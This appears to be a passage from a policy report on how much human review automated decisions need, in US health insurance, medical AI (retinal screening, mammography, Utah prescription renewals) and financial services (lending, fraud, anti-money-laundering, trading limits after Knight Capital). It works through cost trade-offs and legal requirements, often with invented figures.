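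Workers may also find it harder to prove that a decision broke the law. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, warns that when companies have to document less, people lose evidence they would need in a dispute. Her example is the EU's Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through apps a right to human review of automated decisions. If the Omnibus weakens the GDPR, a delivery rider could have less information to support a challenge, even though the right to review would remain.

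Reviewers' poor record gives less support to looser rules than it first appears to, because appeals go to the same kind of reviewer. In the example of 1,000 rejections, a catch rate of 0.2 would cut corrections from 40 to ten under mandatory review, and from four to one under review on request. A legislator choosing between the two would need to know how many wrongly rejected people ask for a review and how often reviewers reverse the decision. Colorado and California could start collecting both figures in 2027.

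A narrower reform would let software approve people without human review and require a person only for refusals. Colorado already reserves its individual notices and review rights for adverse outcomes. The reform would work well for refunds, where paying one customer doesn't prevent the retailer from paying the next. It would work less well for the warehouse jobs, because software that fills all ten vacancies by itself has also rejected every other applicant.

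## Healthcare rules

US health insurers already face a rule that lets software help with approvals but requires a clinician for many refusals. Before paying for a treatment, an insurer often checks that it is medically necessary. Insurers call this utilisation review, or prior authorisation if it happens before the treatment. According to KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), the volume of requests and the paperwork behind each one make this work well suited to automation. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, most of them for utilisation review.

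Insurers have a financial incentive to have people check an AI's approvals rather than its denials, even though wrong denials can harm patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor requests a $3,000 scan. Wrongly approving it costs the insurer $3,000, while wrongly denying it saves the insurer that money but may leave the patient without a diagnosis. Even if one in 20 of the patients wrongly denied a scan appeals and wins, and each appeal costs $500 to handle, the insurer saves an average of $2,825 per wrong denial.

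If a clinician's review costs $30 and catches 80% of mistakes, it is worth paying for, from the insurer's point of view, on any approval that is less than 98.75% likely to be right. Reviewing a denial is never worth the money to the insurer. But if a wrong denial does $20,000 of harm to the patient's health, the benefit to the patient exceeds the cost of the review whenever the denial is less than 99.8% likely to be right. State laws therefore require a clinician for denials.

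### Approvals and denials in California

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) forbids AI and other software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

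The law is less clear about approvals. It doesn't require an insurer's staff to hold a licence to approve a request, and its ban on software mentions only denials, delays and modifications. An insurer could read this as permission to automate approvals, but the law never expressly permits software alone to approve requests, and it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both provisions and doesn't discuss automatic approvals.

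The ban on delay also limits how long a request can wait for a reviewer. An insurer that has the information it needs must normally decide within five business days, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If it can't decide in time, for instance because it needs an expert, it must tell the patient and the provider the reason and when to expect an answer. Unlike in the retailer's refund system, an unanswered request can't become a refusal without notice.

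Insurers therefore need enough clinicians to review the requests that their software doesn't approve. If the software sends clinicians 500 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the insurer needs 11 clinicians working eight-hour days. Denial letters to providers must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a clinician who approves denials without reading the files is likely to get calls from doctors who know the cases.

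### Other states and the limits of state law

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the state laws passed that year share the principle that AI may assist an insurer but can't be the sole basis for denying care. National Law Review reports that since 1 July 2026, Iowa has allowed AI to do the initial review of a request, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make any decision to deny or downgrade it based on medical necessity. Holland & Knight (2025) reports that in Texas, a reviewing company may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision.

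A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a decision may be easy to satisfy. Nebraska has such a ban, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), but an insurer might argue that a reviewer who glances at each case provides a second basis. Arizona instead requires a provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it. Utah will require the reviewer's independent medical judgement from January 2027, and insurers there will have to publish their approval and denial statistics, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. If those statistics showed a sudden rise in denials after an insurer installed new software, a regulator would have a reason to inspect the files.

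Many patients can't rely fully on these laws. Monahan explains that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides much state law and offers patients only limited remedies. A patient insured through an employer may therefore have neither state protection nor a strong federal claim. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sought to pre-empt most state regulation of AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. States continued to pass laws on coverage decisions in 2026.

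### Medicare's private plans and the WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Private insurers run the part called Medicare Advantage. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, told these insurers that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but the decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances. Under the CMS guidance, a prediction of how long a patient will need care can't by itself justify ending payment. California's law takes the same approach, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024).

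Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required prior authorisation for few services. The WISeR pilot programme adds this requirement for selected services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. It began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Private contractors review the requests with AI and other software. If a provider skips prior authorisation, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

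CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal. This safeguard does not cover approvals, so contractors have room to automate them. CMS can also withhold payment from a contractor that makes inaccurate decisions, or remove it from the programme.

The contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent (Jones Day, *CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests for Treatments*, 2025). If that share were 10%, a hypothetical figure, a contractor would earn $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. It would lose that $500 if the clinician reviewing its refusals overturned the decision. Jones Day notes that similar payments led to bad results for providers in earlier Medicare audits, and that several states forbid them for commercial insurers.

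CMS's penalties counter this incentive only if somebody detects the wrong refusals. Appeals will reveal few of them, because a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim (DLA Piper, 2026), and a patient who gives up on the treatment never reaches that stage. CMS would learn more by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals. A bill in Congress, H.R. 6361, would stop the pilot.

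### Cigna and UnitedHealth in court

The insurer Cigna had doctors sign its denials, and patients are suing over how little review those doctors did. According to ProPublica, Cigna's PxDx system let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each claim, as the retailer's employee does on a refund.

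Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding, The Hospitalist reports. The company has also said it runs these checks on common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them, so the system doesn't deny anyone care. The timing reduces the medical harm, although patients can still receive an unexpected bill. If the software only compares codes with a list, a doctor who spends a second on the result adds almost nothing. Cigna's explanation may justify automating the check, but it doesn't show that a doctor reviewed the claim.

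In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the patients had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients say their complaint is about mass denials "without meaningful medical review". The parties were still exchanging evidence in August 2026. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) describes plans to share witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut.

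The case against UnitedHealth concerns care that patients were still receiving. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used it to deny coverage in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). A patient who loses coverage during rehabilitation may have to leave the facility before an appeal succeeds.

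The original complaint alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and almost nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980. The 90% figure may not hold for all denials, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services company, replies that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that it is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company's records could test this. If coverage nearly always ended within a day of the predicted date, even for patients who had recovered poorly, the prediction would in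 practice be determining when coverage ended. The company's account would be much stronger if clinicians often extended care beyond that date for reasons in the patient's notes.

In May 2026, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September to file expert evidence in support of a class action. By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Neither this case nor Cigna's had reached trial, so the allegations about what the reviewers did remained unproven.

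### When medical advice becomes a device

A hospital's software usually advises a doctor about treatment instead of deciding who pays for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some of this software falls outside its control. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software for health professionals isn't a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
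- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a professional's decisions about a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the last condition, the developer must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the patient's kidney result and the relevant guideline. A doctor can check both in a minute. If the program shows only "reduce dose, 94% confidence", she has nothing to check, however high the confidence score is.

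The FDA revised its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January, after critics had argued that the 2022 version added conditions that weren't in the law. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Developers of that software won't have to add a poor second option just to make the output look like a list. But a single answer is easier to accept without thinking, and faulty AI advice misled physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they could have checked it.

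Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the four conditions to the 2016 law. They concern what the software is for and what it shows, and don't require anyone to measure how often doctors notice bad advice. Software that meets them needs no FDA authorisation, so a hospital that buys it may have to do that measurement itself.

Some states also regulate how clinicians use AI. California's AB 1979, signed in September 2026, requires licensed providers to keep their independent professional judgement when AI informs care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). A doctor can't meet that duty by showing that the software was correct on average.

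### An eye test with no reviewer

Software that analyses a medical image can't use the exemption, so its developer has to satisfy the FDA with evidence. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial that year as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

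The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff at ordinary primary-care clinics took the photographs after standardised training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same people, and an independent reading centre graded those images without relying on the AI. Comparing the AI's results with these grades tested the whole procedure, including whether clinic staff could take usable pictures.

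The researchers' preset targets were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the system detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the people whose images could be assessed. Abràmoff had founded the company that made the system and funded the trial, so the preset targets and the outside reading centre were important safeguards.

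At those rates, a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease would miss about 26 cases and make about 74 unnecessary referrals. A specialist sees everyone with a positive result and can correct the unnecessary referrals. Nobody reviews the negative results, so the 26 missed patients depend on their next test, normally a year later. Retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for that test to help, and many of these patients might otherwise have had no eye test at all.

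If the photographs are too poor, the system gives no diagnosis and the clinic must retake them or refer the patient. This threshold, based on input quality, matters because a system that treated unreadable photographs as healthy could clear the patients whose eyes were hardest to photograph.

The FDA cleared a second autonomous retinal system, EyeArt, in 2020, and the American Diabetes Association accepts FDA-authorised AI as an alternative way to screen for retinopathy in its standards of care. Each authorisation covers a specific use, so a clinic can't rely on evidence about retinopathy in adults with diabetes to let the software rule out other eye diseases.

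### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Normally, two radiologists read each one. The AI scored the examinations from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, so the trial tested the combined effect of the marks and the change in the number of readers.

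The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis. With AI, radiologists had a 44% lower reading workload and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Workload here is the number of readings, so the average examination needed about 1.1 readings instead of two, though each reading could take more or less time with AI.

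More detections don't prove that screening has improved, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which screening missed and which appear between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on these. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

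This difference of about 11 women could easily be chance in a trial of this size, though some news reports presented it as a 12% reduction. The trial's main finding was that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. For a hospital short of radiologists, that is enough to justify fewer readings.

The sensitivity figures combine both kinds of cancer:

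| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 338/420 = 80.5% |
| Standard double reading | 262 | 93 | 262/355 = 73.8% |

Epocrates reports that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031) and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If some of those were harmless, the improvement in sensitivity exaggerates the benefit. The women screened with AI had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. This suggests that at least some of the extra cancers were not harmless.

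In the trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, even those the AI scored lowest, so the results don't show that a hospital could let the AI clear low-risk women by itself. The trial also used one AI system in one part of Sweden, so a hospital with different equipment should check how many cancers are among the mammograms that would go to a single reader before it drops the second reader for them.

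### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor. The state has agreed to relax some rules for the company Doctronic, which charges $4 per renewal. Doctronic uses a chatbot to interview patients and aims to send routine renewals straight to a pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says this could reduce clinicians' workload and help patients stay on their medicines.

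Both kinds of error can hurt the patient. An unsafe renewal may continue a drug that now interacts with another one. A wrong refusal may leave someone without blood-pressure pills for weeks, which raises the risk of a stroke. Utah reduces the harm from a refusal by letting the patient see a doctor by video. When an Axios reporter requested a normally eligible drug, the system refused and transferred the request to a doctor (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

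The pilot covers only people with chronic conditions who are stable on their treatment. It excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk medicines and drugs that need regular laboratory tests, according to Medical Economics (2026). techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* adds that the excluded drugs include controlled substances, ADHD and pain medicines, and injections. The AI must pass a case to a physician if the patient reports worrying symptoms or if the AI detects a possible drug interaction. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

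Human review is due to decrease in three phases. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after it goes there for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that about 10% of later renewals will go to a random safety check. Dinsmore and Axios, however, describe the first phase as 250 renewals in each drug class.

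By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a dangerous mistake would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1.2%. If those renewals are spread over about 190 drugs, many drugs will have been tested once or not at all. A limit of 250 per class gives much better evidence for common drugs, though a rare interaction could still go undetected.

The later checks can't protect the patient whose renewal is being reviewed, because that patient may already be taking the drug. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and two are dangerous. A 10% sample would include a dangerous renewal about once every five months. The automatic checks for drug interactions and the list of excluded drugs therefore have to prevent most serious mistakes.

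Doctronic published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 recommended renewals in every 1,000 requests, and without their review the system would send those renewals to the pharmacy. Some disagreements may reflect caution rather than danger, but the rate is far too high for automation unless the company can show that they were minor.

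According to techdatorom, a Doctronic co-founder said before the pilot that the AI matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. The two tests may have counted agreement differently. The pilot's lower figure is the better guide because it comes from real use, although the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review.

Physicians' agreement with the AI also can't reveal when both lacked the same information. If a patient forgets to mention a drug prescribed by another doctor, the AI and the reviewing physician may both approve an unsafe combination. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health records, and compares that access with the information prescribers usually have. Requiring access would give the AI and the physician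 a chance to find the forgotten drug, but it would exclude patients whose records the company can't obtain.

Utah's Medical Board objected that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase, and promised to involve the Board more closely. This answers the objection for now, so the Board's concern applies mainly to the later phases. The 91% agreement rate gives that concern some support.

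### Where the worse error falls

These cases differ in which error does more harm, how easily someone can correct it and how much evidence came before the AI's use.

| Decision | Error with the greater harm | Chance to correct it | Human review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance denial | Refusing necessary care | Appeal, which may come too late | Clinician decides each denial | State rules set no accuracy target |
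| Retinal screening | Missing disease | Next test, usually within a year | None for a negative result | Trial with preset targets |
| Mammography | Missing cancer | Next screening, possibly too late | One or two radiologists | Randomised trial with two years of follow-up |
| Prescription renewal | Renewing an unsafe drug | Pharmacist or patient may stop it | Before renewal at first, then afterwards | Agreement with the company's physicians |

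The evidence required for reducing human review doesn't always match the possible harm. MASAI followed more than 100,000 women to justify removing one of two readers, while Utah may remove the only physician after a few hundred patients. Insurers need no trial before introducing software that recommends denials, because the law relies on a clinician to catch its mistakes. The share of mistakes clinicians catch is therefore the most important measure of safety, but none of these state laws sets a minimum for it.

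A hospital or insurer can use its reviewers better by identifying which AI answer leaves the patient without further help. That answer is a denial from an insurer's software, a negative result from a retinal camera, and a renewal from Utah's chatbot. Using the same confidence cut-off for both possible answers would send reviewers too many of the harmless ones and too few of the others.

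## Financial-services rules

In many US states, only a clinician may refuse a treatment on medical grounds, but US lending law lets software refuse a loan if the lender gives the applicant specific reasons. Rules also differ within finance, partly because a reviewer may have weeks to assess a loan but only a fraction of a second to assess a stock-market order.

| Decision | Time available | Where a person usually comes in | Examples of binding rules |
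|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a loan | Up to 30 days | Borderline applications | US Regulation B |
| Stop a suspicious payment | Seconds, or a few days if the bank holds it | After the software has stopped it | UK payment regulations |
| Report suspected money laundering | About 30 days | Before the bank files the report | US Bank Secrecy Act |
| Send a stock-market order | Less than a second | Setting limits and stopping the system | SEC Rule 15c3-5, EU algorithmic-trading rules |
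| Pay a supplier | Hours or days | Before the money leaves | EU payment-authentication standards |

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey counted uses, so a card-fraud model that decides on a million payments a day counted the same as a tool that sorts a few dozen letters. It also predates most firms' work with AI agents. In a more recent survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). More than half of those, or 29% of all respondents, were still running pilots.

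### Why a loan refusal needs reasons

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. After a refusal, the lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant missed the passing score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

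If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second set of duties. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report, give any credit score the lender used and explain the applicant's right to a free copy and to dispute errors. An applicant can then dispute a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. But the notice is little help if the data are accurate but the score comes from a poor model.

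The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can find the reasons behind an applicant's score by comparing their points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scored 82.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 33 | +2 |
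| Length of credit history | 15 | 16 | −1 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 26 | −6 |
| Debt relative to income | 12 | 27 | −15 |

The main reason for the refusal is the applicant's debt, followed by the short time in the job. An applicant who learns this can pay off a credit card before trying again.

The method is harder to apply to a model with thousands of inputs that affect each other, because two ways of explaining the same refusal may give different reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender using such a model can't excuse a vague notice by pointing to the algorithm's complexity, and can't tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. For example, if a model marked an applicant down because of where she shops, "insufficient income" would be a false reason.

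The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender shouldn't base its process on circulars alone. Circulars interpret the law, but the duty to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions comes from Regulation B and remains even if the CFPB withdraws a circular.

This duty restricts which models a lender can use, but it doesn't require a reviewer. Adding one wouldn't make an unexplainable score explainable, since the employee who signs the refusal wouldn't know what produced it either. If an underwriter turns down someone the model would have approved, the notice must give the underwriter's reasons. In the EU, by contrast, the score itself can count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and the lender may then need to offer human intervention as well as an explanation.

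### Which loans an underwriter should see

A lender that is allowed to automate refusals can still gain from having a person review some applications. Suppose a loan earns $600 if the customer repays and loses $6,000 if the customer defaults. An underwriter costs $40 per application and turns down half of the applicants who would default and 5% of those who would repay. The table shows the lender's expected profit for each choice.

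| Chance of default | Approve automatically | Send to an underwriter | Refuse automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $534 | $494 | $0 |
| 8% | $72 | $244 | $0 |
| 20% | −$720 | −$184 | $0 |

The underwriter is worth the cost when the chance of default is between about 2.3% and 14.8%. Below that range there are too few bad loans to find, and above it even the underwriter approves too many of them. A lender therefore needs two cut-offs, whereas the refund agent needed only one, because the lender can automate both clear approvals and clear refusals without hurting its own profit.

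As in hiring, the upper cut-off does not account for the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant. The notice gives a creditworthy person a stated reason to dispute, but few people will recognise when a plausible reason came from a badly trained model.

The calculation also assumes that the underwriter is equally good at every level of risk. A lender can check this by comparing the model's predictions with repayments on the loans that underwriters approved. It should also compare approval rates between groups, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by underwriters as well as by software, and discretion in borderline cases makes discrimination possible.

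### Missed fraud and blocked customers

Fraud is so rare that even a good model can block many more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs $500, and each genuine payment the bank blocks costs $10 in phone calls and lost business.

| Cut-off | Frauds stopped | Genuine payments blocked | Cost of missed fraud | Cost of wrongful blocks | Total |
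|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 200 | $250,000 | $2,000 | $252,000 |
| Medium | 800 | 5,200 | $100,000 | $52,000 | $152,000 |
| Low | 900 | 29,100 | $50,000 | $291,000 | $341,000 |

The medium cut-off is cheapest, although 87% of the payments it blocks are genuine. Blocking a payment breaks even when the chance of fraud is about 2% (10/510). When the bank lowers the cut-off from high to medium, 5.7% of the extra payments it blocks are fraudulent, compared with only 0.4% when it lowers the cut-off again from medium to low.

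If the bank can resolve each block for $1 by texting the customer, the total cost of the low cut-off falls to $79,100, making it the cheapest of the three. The bank would then interrupt almost 30,000 payments instead of 6,000. This assumes that customers reply quickly and that the fraudster doesn't control the phone.

A confirmation also fails when a criminal has persuaded the customer to pay, because a person who believes she is moving her savings to a "safe account" will confirm the transfer. An employee who phones to ask what the payment is for may uncover the deception, so it makes sense to save phone calls for large transfers to new recipients and use texts for ordinary card payments.

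British law allows a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days, so the bank can't leave the case in a queue until someone has time. Since October 2024, UK rules have also required banks to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each bearing half. This gives the sending bank a reason to question the transfer and the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect the money. But since each bears only half the loss, each will still pay for less review than the whole loss would justify.

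People can also review fraud rules instead of individual payments. In a case study from draft guidance by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, an agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud and staff approve each one. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* links the draft's approach to the limits of human review at scale. Before a rule goes live, the reviewer should see how many genuine customers it would have blocked last month, because one rule may affect thousands of payments.

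### Money-laundering alerts and the cases below the line

Banks usually find out about card fraud because a customer notices the missing money, but no customer complains about money laundering. A bank that raises its cut-off for laundering alerts will see fewer alerts and no increase in reported losses, even if it now misses most of the laundering through its accounts.

A bank may lose little money from laundering itself, so an expected-cost calculation based on its own losses would favour very few reviews. But under the US Bank Secrecy Act's rules, a bank must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more regardless of its own losses, generally within 30 days of detecting facts that call for a report. The rules don't set a score at which the bank's software must raise an alert. A separate New York regulation requires the banks it covers to test their monitoring before and after they introduce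 it and to certify their compliance every year.

Banks review a random sample of cases just below a cut-off to find out what it misses, which they call below-the-line testing. Suppose 20,000 customers fall in the band below the cut-off, and analysts investigate 500 of them as thoroughly as customers who trigger an alert. They find five who should have been reported. That suggests about 200 missed cases in the band, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90 to 460.

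The bank could lower the cut-off to include the whole band, but its analysts would have to investigate 20,000 more customers to find those 200. It could first look at what the five had in common. If four of them received many small transfers and sent the money abroad within a day, a rule for that pattern might find most of the missed cases with far fewer alerts.

Even if the bank finds no missed cases in a sample of 300, there could still be almost 200 among the 20,000. The bank should also take a smaller sample from far below the cut-off, because the model may give a low score to a new laundering method that wasn't in its training data.

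Analysts who know that a case scored below the alert threshold may expect to find nothing and read it less carefully. The bank can mix these cases with ordinary alerts and hide the score until the analyst has decided.

People can evade a fixed, published money threshold by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long split deposits to stay below that figure. Congress made such splitting a crime, and banks look for a series of smaller deposits as well as single large ones. The refund agent's daily cap also guards against splitting.

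Appeals also work badly here. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has filed a suspicious-activity report about them, so if the bank then closes their account, they may never learn what to contest. The analyst's check before filing is therefore the main chance to prevent a mistake. Automating the closing of alerts gives customers a faster answer, but automating the reports would remove the analyst's check.

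### Trading limits and the Knight Capital loss

A trading system can send thousands of orders before an employee has read the first one. US and EU rules therefore require firms to set limits in advance and use software to enforce them on every order. The EU also requires firms to have a way to stop the system.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. A broker must have controls to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, appear to have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so that customers can't switch them off. It must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC lets each broker set its own thresholds.

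The failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, shows the danger of trading without working limits. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight installed new code on its order-routing system in the days before 1 August 2012, but a technician missed one of the system's eight servers. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on.

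When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders because the old function no longer recognised when a customer's order was complete. Knight sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It bought and sold shares in 154 companies and lost more than $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted trades ended up, but it hadn't connected the cap to a control that could block new orders, so orders continued after the account passed the cap. A deployer of any AI agent can make the same mistake by recording a spending limit in a dashboard that isn't connected to the payment tool.

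Knight's staff also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then activated the old function too.

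Human approval of the software change could have prevented Knight's loss, though approving each order would have been impractical. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. A technician can compare the code on eight servers in minutes, the evening before trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market-access rule, far less than the trading loss.

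The EU's rules are more detailed. A 2017 regulation, usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages their systems send. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At its average rate, Knight's system would have sent more than 7,000 orders in five seconds, so an alert can't replace a limit that is applied before an order is sent.

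RTS 6 also requires human sign-off in two cases. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that a limit has blocked, its risk-management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may override the limit only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances.

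A firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Doing so can leave it exposed to a fall in the price if it has bought shares but not yet sold the contracts meant to offset them. The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a gradual alternative to a full shutdown, in which a system passes from autonomous to human operation. For a trading desk, this could mean blocking trades that add to a position while allowing trades that reduce it.

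### Authorising a payment

When a company pays suppliers, there is time for a person to check each transaction. Finance departments have long divided this work so that the employee who enters a payment can't approve it, and large payments need two approvers. The same controls suit an AI agent, which can match an invoice with an order and prepare the payment, but an employee releases the money.

The FSB's draft lists similar controls for agents that handle money, especially customers' money: human approval or dual authorisation above a value it doesn't specify, no direct access to the payment system and a record of every transaction.

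A firm can calculate the amount above which a second approver is worth the cost. Suppose 1% of invoices are wrong, each review costs $4 and the first approver catches 80% of the errors. The first review is then worth its cost on invoices above $500. If the second approver catches 80% of the remaining errors, the second review is worth its cost only above $2,500, because the first has caught most of the errors.

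The second approver often catches much less. Someone who sees a colleague's signature may assume that the colleague checked the details. If the second approver finds only 20% of the remaining errors, the two together catch 84% instead of 96%, and the second review isn't worth its cost for payments below $10,000. The firm can instead have one person check that the goods arrived and the other confirm the supplier's bank details.

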